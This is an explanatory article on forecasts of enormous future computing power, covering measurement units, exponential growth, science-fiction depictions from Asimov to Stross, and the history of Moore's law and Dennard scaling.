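# Forecasts of enormous future computing power, from science fiction and technologists

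## What is being forecast, and in what units

Novelists, engineers and futurists have predicted for decades that there will be far more computing power than there is today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) by observing that many works of science fiction, and some forecasts by serious technologists and futurologists, predict "enormous amounts of computing power". He then asked what would follow if the predictions were right.

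"Enormous" has meant very different amounts of computing power. The figures that Bostrom gathered range from about 10¹⁴ operations per second, the lowest estimate of the computing needed to match one human brain, to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, a physical ceiling for a computer that weighs one kilogram. A graphics card for video games now reaches the lower figure. The two figures are nearly 37 powers of ten apart, so it matters a good deal what each forecaster counted and for what kind of machine.

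### Operations, instructions and FLOP

An operation is one elementary step of calculation, such as adding two numbers. Forecasters usually measure computing power in operations per second, but they differ in which steps they count. Older forecasts often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a fetch from memory. Newer ones mostly use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Forecasters commonly treat an instruction as one operation, which makes 10¹⁴ operations per second equal to 100 million MIPS.

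FLOP measures a total number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

The numbers are written as powers of ten because they are too long to write out in full. For example, 10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros, and each additional zero adds one order of magnitude. Engineers also use the prefixes tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸), so an exaflop/s is a quintillion floating-point operations per second.

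Even a FLOP can vary, because a chip can work on long, exact numbers or short, rough ones, and it handles the short ones much faster. Nvidia's RTX 5090 was still the most powerful gaming chip in October 2026, according to VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026). Nvidia rates it at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. On 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for many AI programs, the rating is 1,676 trillion, or 3,352 trillion with a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros. TechPowerUp lists it at only 1.6 trillion on 64-bit numbers, which supercomputer rankings require. All of these figures are correct, though the highest is about 2,000 times the lowest.

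Large machines have the same problem, and their measured speed also depends on the test. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, kept first place in November 2026 in the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking by TOP500 (2026). It solved the ranking's test problem, a large system of linear equations, at 2.198 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. In the June edition, TOP500 (2026) listed its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflop/s and its speed on a test that allows some lower-precision arithmetic as 7.92 exaflop/s. Another test, HPCG, has computing patterns closer to those of real scientific programs, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). LineShine also ranks first on HPCG, at 0.022 exaflop/s, a hundredth of its speed on the ranking's test.

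Operations per second also doesn't measure how fast a machine can move data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity includes memory and the links between chips. Operations per second remains in use mainly because almost every forecast, early or late, is stated in that unit.

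### Exponential growth

Most dated forecasts assume that computing power grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. Forecasters usually express the pace as a doubling time. Suppose a computer performs one million operations per second, and the speed of its successors doubles every two years. After ten years, or five doublings, the speed is 32 million operations per second. After twenty years it is about a billion, and after forty about a trillion. In general, a quantity that starts at N and doubles every T years reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years.

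By the same arithmetic, a disagreement about units becomes a disagreement about dates. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, so if speed doubles every two years, two people who differ by a factor of a thousand over how fast today's machine is will forecast the same milestone about twenty years apart. The RTX 5090 shows how easily they can differ by that much. A factor of a thousand hardly matters for an undated forecast of 10⁴² operations per second.

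### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

A forecast that "computing power will grow a thousandfold" could refer to the speed of one chip, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys, the power of the largest single machine, or the world's total. These change at different rates, and sometimes one rises while another falls.

The speed of a single chip is the simplest quantity being forecast. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 35.6 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s in the RTX 3090 to 82.6 trillion in the 4090 and 104.8 trillion in the 5090. Its speed nearly tripled in a little over four years, while its power draw rose from 350 to 575 watts.

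Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum buys, usually $1,000 in constant dollars. Many of the best-known forecasts are about this quantity, which can fall even when chips get no slower. Nvidia's RTX 5080 launched at $999, but by August 2026 its median US price was $1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* (2026), and the best Nvidia card of that generation under $1,000 was the RTX 5070. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists 988 trillion low-precision operations per second for the 5070 and 1,801 trillion for the 5080, so $1,000 bought a little over half as much computing power as it had at launch. In October the 5080 cost about $2,200, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*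 attributes the increase to AI data centers absorbing the supply of components.

Whether price-performance rose or fell in 2026 depended on the buyer, and for those data centers it rose. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over.

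It is also not obvious what counts as the largest single machine. LineShine heads the official ranking, but the companies that build the biggest AI data centers mostly do not enter them. Epoch AI measures those sites in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's rated peak of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The group calls this figure an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. The largest known site by this measure, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, equals 1.5 million H100s.

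Converting that to operations per second again depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* counts each H100 as about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which fits 16-bit arithmetic; the rated peak at 8 bits is about twice as high. At the 8-bit rate, Colossus 2 comes to roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is over a thousand times LineShine's score, but it compares a rated 8-bit peak with a measured 64-bit result, so the ratio should not be read as the machines' relative speed.

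Figures for the world's total computing power also differ widely. The 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list together reached 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, or about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. This count covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so it excludes phones, laptops and games consoles. National figures are also hard to compare. An official of China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026. Taken at face value, that would be 132 times the TOP500 total, but Global Times notes that the ministry measures capacity differently from the ranking.

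The speed of the largest machine is roughly its price-performance multiplied by what its owner spent on it, and the world's total computing power is the same product summed over all buyers. The largest machine's speed can therefore grow much faster than price-performance, as long as budgets grow too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, through more chips as well as better ones. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over ten years, a seven-month doubling would multiply computing power about 145,000 times, while growth of 49% a year would multiply it about 54 times. A forecaster who used the first rate to predict a quantity growing at the second would be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Budgets also cannot double every few months for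 long, so extending a trend in the largest machine is riskier than extending one in price-performance.

### Trend extrapolation and feasibility arguments

One of the two main ways forecasters support a large number is trend extrapolation. They plot past measurements, fit a growth rate, and assume that it will continue. This gives a date, so anyone can check the forecast when that date arrives. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted when an affordable computer would match a human brain, mainly used this method.

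These forecasts are weakest in their choice of series. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several long records of price-performance and found that the pace varied with the unit and period. Since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, but FLOP/s per dollar only every 7.7 years. Over the most recent quarter-century, tenfold growth took about four years in either unit. Data from about 2011 to 2017 gave ten to sixteen years. Someone extending these trends could correctly calculate that $1,000 would buy a thousand times more computing power in 12 years, 23 years, or anything from 30 to 48. The records are also less independent than they look. The economist William Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, and a later series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber also goes back largely to Moravec.

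In a feasibility argument, the forecaster describes a machine, or sometimes only the matter and energy available to one, and argues that the known laws of physics would permit a certain speed. The argument doesn't use past growth, so it doesn't produce a date. Bostrom uses such arguments to set a lower bound on what a very advanced civilisation could compute, assuming only mechanisms that scientists already understand. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" if it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and limits on material and energy allow. He says his purposes "require no assumptions about the time-scale", and that the reasoning would work as well if this stage were hundreds of thousands of years away.

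A missed date refutes an extrapolated trend, whereas a feasibility argument fails only if someone finds a mistake in its physics or engineering. A feasibility argument can be correct even if nobody ever builds the machine, whether because of cost, lack of interest, or the collapse of the civilisation. Some forecasters combine the methods, using a trend for the date and physics to argue that the trend can continue. In those cases the physics supports only the claim that the trend can continue and doesn't make the date more accurate.

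### A scale of magnitudes

The three largest forecasts on the scale below appear in Bostrom's paper and are based on feasibility. The figure of 10²¹ comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who outlined a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube. Robert Bradbury, who wrote about computers as large as planets and stars, gave a rough estimate of 10⁴². The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the last figure as an upper bound.

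| Operations per second | Machine | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | RTX 5090 graphics chip | Rated peak, 32-bit |
| 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | One human brain | Range of estimates cited by Bostrom |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | LineShine, the fastest ranked supercomputer | Measured, 64-bit |
| 10²¹ | Computer the size of a sugar cube | Drexler's design, in instructions |
| 3 × 10²¹ | Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center | Rated peak, 8-bit, from Epoch AI's estimate |
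| 10⁴² | Computer with the mass of a large planet | Bradbury's rough estimate |
| 5 × 10⁵⁰ | Computer of one kilogram | Lloyd's upper bound, in logical operations |

Speed alone is a poor measure of how close anyone has come to building these machines. Colossus 2 has already passed 10²¹, if 8-bit operations count, but the largest AI data centers draw close to a gigawatt of power. Drexler's figure is for a device that fits on a fingertip, excluding its cooling and power supply, and the small size is what makes his forecast bold. Lloyd's figure, unlike the other two, is the limit that known physics sets for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd gives no design for reaching it, so Bostrom builds on the more modest 10⁴².

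Extending the trend in computer speeds is not a reliable way to date the larger machines in the table. From LineShine's speed, a doubling every two years would reach 10⁴² in about 157 years, but a machine of that kind needs a planet's mass of material. Every measurement behind the trend comes from computers that were built in rooms and warehouses and paid for out of ordinary budgets.

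## Vast computers in science fiction

In 1956, nine years before Gordon Moore published the first version of Moore's law, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each published a story in which computers are still running a billion years from now. Neither writer had a trend in computing power to extrapolate, and neither gave a speed in operations per second. In 2005 Charles Stross published a novel with bulletins that give the solar system's computing power in MIPS, decade by decade. Stross could draw on forecasts by technologists, who had themselves been reading science fiction.

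### Asimov and Clarke in 1956

Asimov's "The Last Question" begins in May 2061 with Multivac, a computer several miles long that has just worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight. Two of its attendants ask it whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running-down of the universe, but Multivac has too little data to answer. People later ask a series of greater machines the same question. Fandom's *The Last Question* lists these as the Microvac, the Galactic AC, the Universal AC and the Cosmic AC. The Cosmic AC exists in hyperspace and finds the answer after the universe has died.

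Asimov gives one engineering reason for the growth in computing power. Computers get bigger for a thousand years, until each planet has one that covers a hundred square miles. Then "molecular valves" replace transistors, and the same power fits into half a spaceship. Each family now has its own Microvac, and *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, an essay on the story, highlights the line that describes it as "many times more complicated" than Multivac. In the Galactic AC, surges of "sub-mesons" replace the valves, though Asimov doesn't explain how. He gives no mechanism for the later machines.

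Clarke set *The City and the Stars* more than a billion years in the future, in the sealed city of Diaspar. The city's Central Computer stores the pattern of every building and citizen, though only about one citizen in a hundred is alive at a time. Grand Central Arena's *On My Shelves* describes the "eternity circuits" that create and destroy matter from these stored patterns, so that nothing in the city wears out. The engineers in the novel follow a rule that machines should have no moving parts, but Clarke doesn't explain how the circuits work.

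Clarke didn't base Diaspar's billion years on any rate of technical progress. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) describes how he was affected by Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which he read at twelve and which spans about two billion years of human history. Clarke's account of Diaspar is closer to an argument that such a computer is feasible, though without the physics to support it, than to a forecast, and no one alive today will be able to check it.

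### Vinge's nearer dates

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, set vast computing power much closer to the present. In his novella *True Names* (1981), two hackers seize most of the computers on a worldwide network and find that their minds expand with the processing power. Their opponent, the Mailman, turns out to be a program that communicates only by messages with long delays because it is too slow to imitate a person in live conversation.

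In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have spent centuries in stasis fields emerge to find that humanity vanished in the 23rd century. Some of them suspect that accelerating technology, including direct links between brains and computers, carried everyone else beyond human understanding. Vinge expected a feedback loop in which better minds build better machines and the machines improve the minds. He gave no figure for the resulting computing power because he thought a novelist couldn't see that far. In 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by NASA that science fiction writers who extrapolated honestly kept running into a wall across the future. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

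### Egan's shortage

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), computing power is scarce. Clinics scan the brains of the rich and the dying, and computers run the scans as conscious software people called Copies. In June 2045, one Copy runs on a cubic metre of optical crystal with over a billion processors, at whichever site in the world bid lowest for the job. The Copy still runs seventeen times slower than a living brain, so a relative who slows down to match it takes half a week to spend an afternoon together.

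In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, computing power trades on an exchange in units of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) instructions per second. In November 2050, a project to steer typhoons outbids everyone else for all the power on the market. Maria, a hobbyist, loses her connection in the middle of an experiment on simulated bacteria. The winning bid is six hundred times the most she was willing to pay. Big companies, big science and the military have their own machines, so the shortage affects people like her, tens of thousands of researchers, and a few thousand Copies (simulated people).

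Egan gives an economic reason for the shortage. A wealthy Copy says that the price of computation has risen for fifteen years but is sure to fall again, and that people can always build more supercomputers. His visitor, Paul Durham, replies that demand from Copies and from weather control will almost certainly grow faster than supply.

Hardware improves slowly in Egan's future. His first Copy, in 2024, takes almost three hours to speak fifteen words. If a person would take about six seconds to say them, that Copy runs some 1,800 times too slowly. By 2045 the slowdown has fallen to a factor of seventeen, which implies that speed doubled roughly every three years, but the factor is still seventeen in 2050.

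Nobody ran a conscious copy of a human brain in 2024, so that date was wrong. The bidding war was a more accurate forecast, since AI data centers drove up the price of graphics cards for other buyers in 2026. But the data centers' own computing kept getting cheaper, and one year of higher graphics card prices is far short of a fifteen-year rise.

### Stross's abundance

In *Troubadour*, the second chapter of his novel *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) puts the turning point in the 2010s, when new microprocessors are about to add more processing power to the world each day than new babies do. He attributes this to Moore's law. About ten years later, the solar system is due to reach one MIPS per gram of planetary matter, which Stross treats as the threshold of a "singularity", a point past which extrapolation is meaningless. He doesn't explain why the threshold should be one MIPS per gram.

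The later bulletins, which *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* collects, continue the count. The right-hand column below converts his figures.

| Point in the novel | Stross's figure | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Second decade of the century | Factories add 10²³ MIPS a day | 10²⁹ more each day |
| Fourth decade | Processors reach 10³³ MIPS | 10³⁹ |
| Fifth decade | About 1,000 MIPS per gram | 2 × 10³⁹ |
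| After the dismantling of the innermost planets | 10⁴² MIPS | 10⁴⁸ |

Moore's law alone would not produce this growth. For the total to reach one MIPS per gram on Stross's schedule, the factories' daily output would have to double about every eight months. He seems to have known this, because in the fourth decade the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. The record for the largest AI data center has grown at close to that rate since 2024.

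Stross also lets the growth stall. By the fifth decade the processors have used up the matter within easy reach, and total computing power can't rise much until someone takes the larger planets apart. Dismantling the gas giants is expected to take thousands of years, and lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with the sun's whole output. Like some of the technologists, he uses a trend for the early dates and physics to set the upper limit.

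Stross is much less careful with the absolute numbers. Nine billion people supply 10²⁸ MIPS in the fourth decade, or about 10²⁴ operations per second for each brain, which is ten million times the highest estimate Bostrom cites. By his figures, each ordinary microprocessor of the 2010s would match Colossus 2, the largest AI data center known in 2026. Stross may have written MIPS where he meant instructions per second. With that correction, a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the last row of the table becomes 10⁴², the same as Robert Bradbury's estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

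Even with the corrected figure, he was far too early. It implies that factories in the 2010s would add 10²³ operations per second of computing capacity every day, more than twice the total capacity of the world's dedicated AI chips in March 2026.

### Writers who foresaw too little

Other writers underestimated future computers. JF Ptak Science Books (2011) recalls an early Multivac story from 1955 in which Asimov compared the machine's power to that of half a million ENIACs. ENIAC, the room-sized American computer completed in 1945, could do about 5,000 additions per second, so half a million of them could do 2.5 billion. The graphics card at the bottom of the previous section's scale does about 40,000 times as many, counting each floating-point operation as one addition.

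Robert Heinlein's starships have computers, but people still do much of the work. In *Starman Jones* (1953), officers look up figures in printed tables and convert them to binary before entering them in the machine. The teenage narrator of *Have Space Suit—Will Travel* (1958) lives in an age of Moon bases but still treasures his slide rule.

Asimov's larger error was about size. In "The Last Question" computers shrink only after a thousand years of growth, but Intel began selling a processor on a single chip in 1971, fifteen years after the story came out. He did not foresee that computing power would spread into billions of small, cheap machines before the giant ones reached anything like Multivac's scale.

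### Borrowing in both directions

Some technologists have acknowledged borrowing from science fiction. The astrophysicists Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with colleagues, proposed building computers from the carbon-rich dust that old stars shed. They called these computers "black clouds" and, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), acknowledged the source as Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel *The Black Cloud*, about an intelligent cloud of gas and dust that approaches the solar system. Sandberg's *Jupiter Brains*, a study of how physics limits very large computers, credits one of its terms to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991), which introduced "infomorph" for a mind that exists as information in a computer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword to *True Names*.

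In these cases the technologists took a name or an image from the fiction and had to supply the physics themselves. Occasionally they tested the fiction against physics. *Re: Upload rehearsal?*, a 1996 post to the Extropians mailing list, where many early enthusiasts for such technologies met, discussed the ever-growing simulated world in *Permutation City*. The post brought in the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold. If the bound for the whole of spacetime is finite, the simulated world must eventually stop growing.

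Science fiction has also borrowed from technologists, most visibly in Stross's *Accelerando*. The narrator speaks of "mind children", the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and of a "Vinge catastrophe". The novel's posthumans build a "Matrioshka brain", nested shells of computers around a star, which Bradbury (1999) had proposed in *Matrioshka Brains*. Bradbury estimated that existing trends in silicon production would yield enough microprocessors for one by 2250, but in the novel it is half-built before 2100. Fourmilab, reviewing the novel, calls its scenario essentially Ray Kurzweil's.

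That last link is the reviewer's judgement, not a statement by Stross. In the acknowledgements to *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) thanks some twenty early readers, but not Bradbury, Kurzweil or Moravec. The shared vocabulary is good evidence that Stross knew the ideas, at first or second hand, but it doesn't show where he got his numbers.

Similar ideas in science fiction and in technologists' writing don't prove that one borrowed from the other. Much of Egan's *Permutation City* depends on Durham's "dust theory", that a mind needs no particular computer because its states could be scattered through space and time in any order. Egan considers the ideas in an essay by Moravec essentially identical, but he says that a reader pointed the essay out to him, and he lists it only as further reading. Similarly, Ellis, in *morning computer making the moon compute*, sets a proposal to turn the Moon into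 a supercomputer beside a speech in *Accelerando* about the same idea. The match is striking, but it doesn't show whether the proposers had read Stross.

### What a story can be evidence for

Someone who doubts that the idea of a vast computer makes sense may learn something from a novel. Egan had to decide what a Copy sees at the edge of its vision, what happens when it eats, and who pays for the processors. An idea that still makes sense after being worked out in such detail is less likely to contain a hidden contradiction than one stated in a single sentence.

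*Permutation City* is weak evidence of what computers could do, because a novelist can avoid dealing with a contradiction. In one of Durham's experiments, a computer jumps a Copy ten seconds ahead and then calculates the intervening states backwards. *Dust*, a reader's critique, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, including the Copy's memories, without first calculating the states that lead to it. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that the jump is almost certainly impossible. He kept it because it was the simplest way to dramatise his point and he thought further complications would lose too many readers. He also takes the theory itself "not very seriously", so the novel does not give his considered view of either the jump or the theory.

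Stories are better evidence that an idea is widely held than that it is true, and Bostrom used them roughly this way before taking his numbers from engineers and physicists. But counting stories overstates how many people reached the idea independently. If Stross took his Matrioshka brain from Bradbury, finding the machine in both writers' work gives a reader only one independent argument for it.

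Appearing in fiction doesn't make these machines likely, because novelists choose futures that are interesting. When readers asked why characters who think that every outcome happens anyway would still strive for anything, Egan answered that some people would give up and some wouldn't, and "I chose the more interesting story." He was explaining his characters, but writers choose their machines in much the same way. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* says that Stross was trying to tell a good story that humans could follow, which is a source of bias, although he wasn't also biased by trying to bring about a political outcome.

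It's unclear whether the bias in fiction is toward too much computing power or too little. Writers who want spectacle have reason to imagine computers the size of solar systems. But writers also need characters whom readers can understand, which gives them reason to keep computing power scarce, as Egan did, or to move the transformation offstage, as Vinge did. So readers can't correct for the bias by lowering every fictional forecast.

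Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 11%. *Accelerando* includes far more than ten, among them uploaded lobsters, self-aware corporations and a signal from aliens, though its forecast of computing power doesn't depend on all of them.

Readers then remember only some of the stories. Asimov recalled that innumerable people asked him whether he had written "The Last Question". They had forgotten the title and often the author, but never the ending, which they remembered because it was good. *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* describes Asimov as known for prophesying many technological changes, but the half a million ENIACs are not part of that reputation. Estimating how often science fiction writers get computers right would require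 counting the forgotten stories along with the famous ones, and choosing them without knowing how things turned out.

The result of the count would also depend on its date. In the 1990s, when personal computers were common in offices, Multivac looked like a plain mistake. In 2026, more than a billion people put questions to AI systems that run in enormous data centers, and the same story looks much more prescient.

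## Moore's law, the trend behind most of the forecasts

Moore's law, which Stross credited for the abundance in *Accelerando*, began as a line through five data points. In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (chips), which hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he plotted the number of components per chip from 1959 to 1964 and extended the line to 1975.

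### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But every extra component is another chance for a defect to ruin the chip, and past a certain point the wasted chips cost more than the sharing saves. In 1965 that point was about 50 components. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

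Moore had no theory of why the number of components on a chip doubled every year, but he argued that nothing physical stood in the way. He said existing optical methods could fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch, and getting more working chips out of each batch needed only engineering effort. So even the first version of Moore's law combined an extrapolated trend with a feasibility argument. Moore expected the rate to hold in the short term. He called it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, but saw no reason to think it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

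Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the number had approximately doubled every year, though he was now counting the components on the most complex chips rather than on the chips with the cheapest components. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less space between components.

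By 1975 there was little space left to save on a chip. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The other two causes had together multiplied the count by 640 in sixteen years, or doubled it every 21 months. Looking at the causes let him forecast a slowdown that the trend line did not show.

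Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, was the first to call the trend a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. People often quote a third version, in which the doubling takes 18 months. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) attributes this version to Moore's second forecast, although Moore wrote two years. Over a twenty-year forecast, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 10,000, while doubling every two years gives about 1,000.

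### Why smaller transistors were also faster

Having more components doesn't by itself make a computer faster or keep it cool. For about thirty years smaller components did both, thanks to a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, considered what happens when engineers divide every length in a transistor by the same factor, κ. The engineers also divide the voltage by κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of impurities that they add to the silicon. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor works like a scale model of the large one. Four things follow:

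- Each transistor takes up κ² times less area, so κ² times as many fit on a chip.
- The current falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses κ² times less of it.
- The chip therefore gives off the same heat per unit area as before.
- The charge that a transistor must move falls by κ² and the current by only κ, so it switches κ times faster.

Dennard and colleagues made transistors with κ = 5, and their measurements largely matched the theory. A chip built this way would have 25 times as many transistors, each switching five times as fast, and would run no hotter. In practice, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), a new manufacturing process halved both the area and the power of a transistor about every 18 months. Without this scaling, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted, as Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary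 condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out.

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that how steeply it grows depends on temperature, not size, so this property did not scale as transistors shrank. After decades of lower voltages, the leakage was no longer negligible, and engineers could not keep cutting the voltage in step with the size. If they had held the voltage fixed and kept raising the speed, every doubling of the transistor count would have doubled the heat per unit area.

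*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005. Intel had already cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, 2025). The end of Dennard scaling sharply slowed the growth of clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor runs per second. In Nordhaus's data, the typical computer of 2000–2006 ran ten times as many cycles per second as that of the 1990s. But chips had already reached 3 billion cycles per second in 2008, and *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts the limit in 2022 at 5 to 6 billion, so clock speed at most doubled in fourteen years.

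### Parallel and specialised chips

The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, so designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A chip's power use grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and slower cores can run at lower voltages. If halving the speed allows a 30% cut in voltage, two slow cores do the work of one fast core on about half the power.

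This works only if the program can be divided between the cores. If a tenth of it has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Heat also remained a problem. According to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), two rounds of shrinking made room for four times as many cores, but a chip could power only half of them at once. Engineers call the unpowered part "dark silicon".

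Graphics chips took parallel work much further, since drawing a picture means doing the same arithmetic for millions of points. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which many small units can also do in parallel. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced how Nvidia specialised its chips for this. In 2017 it added "tensor cores", each able to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in a single clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together with the hardware for 16-bit numbers that Nvidia had introduced a year earlier, tensor cores raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

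Scientific programs that need 64-bit numbers have gained much less. Nvidia's top chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since the H100 of 2022, because the company uses the chip space for AI instead. The gains also require more power and money than they did under Dennard scaling. Nvidia's best data-center chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and the launch price of its best chips rose by about 23% a year.

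### Computing per dollar since the 1940s

Nordhaus compiled the longest record of price-performance, comparing machines from the nineteenth century onward. His unit of speed was that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiplies them in about 80. He measured mechanical calculators by the time they took to add, and modern computers by standard sets of test programs. He then divided each machine's speed by the cost of owning and running it.

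*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), a draft that covered 107 devices, found that performance had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940, or a doubling every 19 months. A 2002 revision lowered the average to nearly 50%. The version published in 2007 covered 253 devices and estimated a separate rate for each decade. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates to ordinary annual growth.

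| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Someone extrapolating in 1985 from the previous ten years would have expected $1,000 to buy about nine times as much computing by 1995. Nordhaus estimates that it bought about 1,700 times as much. He could not determine when growth slowed or why. Growth is slowest in the 1960s in his 2001 draft, but in 1975–1985 in the published version. The sixty-year average is more reliable than the rate for any one decade, which is a problem for forecasters because they usually have better data on the recent past.

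Nordhaus's record also shows that computing was getting cheaper quickly long before Moore's article. Its cost had hardly fallen for decades until around 1944, when the first machines with relays and vacuum tubes appeared and the trend changed. Ray Kurzweil later claimed that the growth had continued through five successive technologies, the latest of which was the chip. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply, because computers gained from higher clock speeds and better designs as well as denser chips.

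### Warnings that the trend would end

Moore himself raised the first doubt in 1965, when he asked whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip. He answered that chips are flat, so every component is close to a surface that can be cooled, and that smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit area. He was right for about forty years, until Dennard scaling ended and heat became the main limit.

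In the mid-1970s Moore warned that the gains from clever design were running out, and he was right that progress would slow. He also said that engineers should expect no basic problems at least until the lines on a chip were a micrometre wide. That was as far as anyone could then predict with confidence, rather than a limit on progress. By 2008 manufacturers were making what they called 45-nanometre chips, nominally over twenty times finer.

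A new obstacle appeared in the mid-1990s. According to *Thermodynamic Computing*, delays in the wires began to matter more than the speed of the transistors. Computing per dollar still grew by 84% a year over the following decade, by Nordhaus's estimates. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the industry's own roadmap predicted in 2010 that transistor counts would double only every three years after 2013. In a well-known 2011 paper, Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and others argued that dark silicon would end the gains from adding cores. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the era of multicore processors over.

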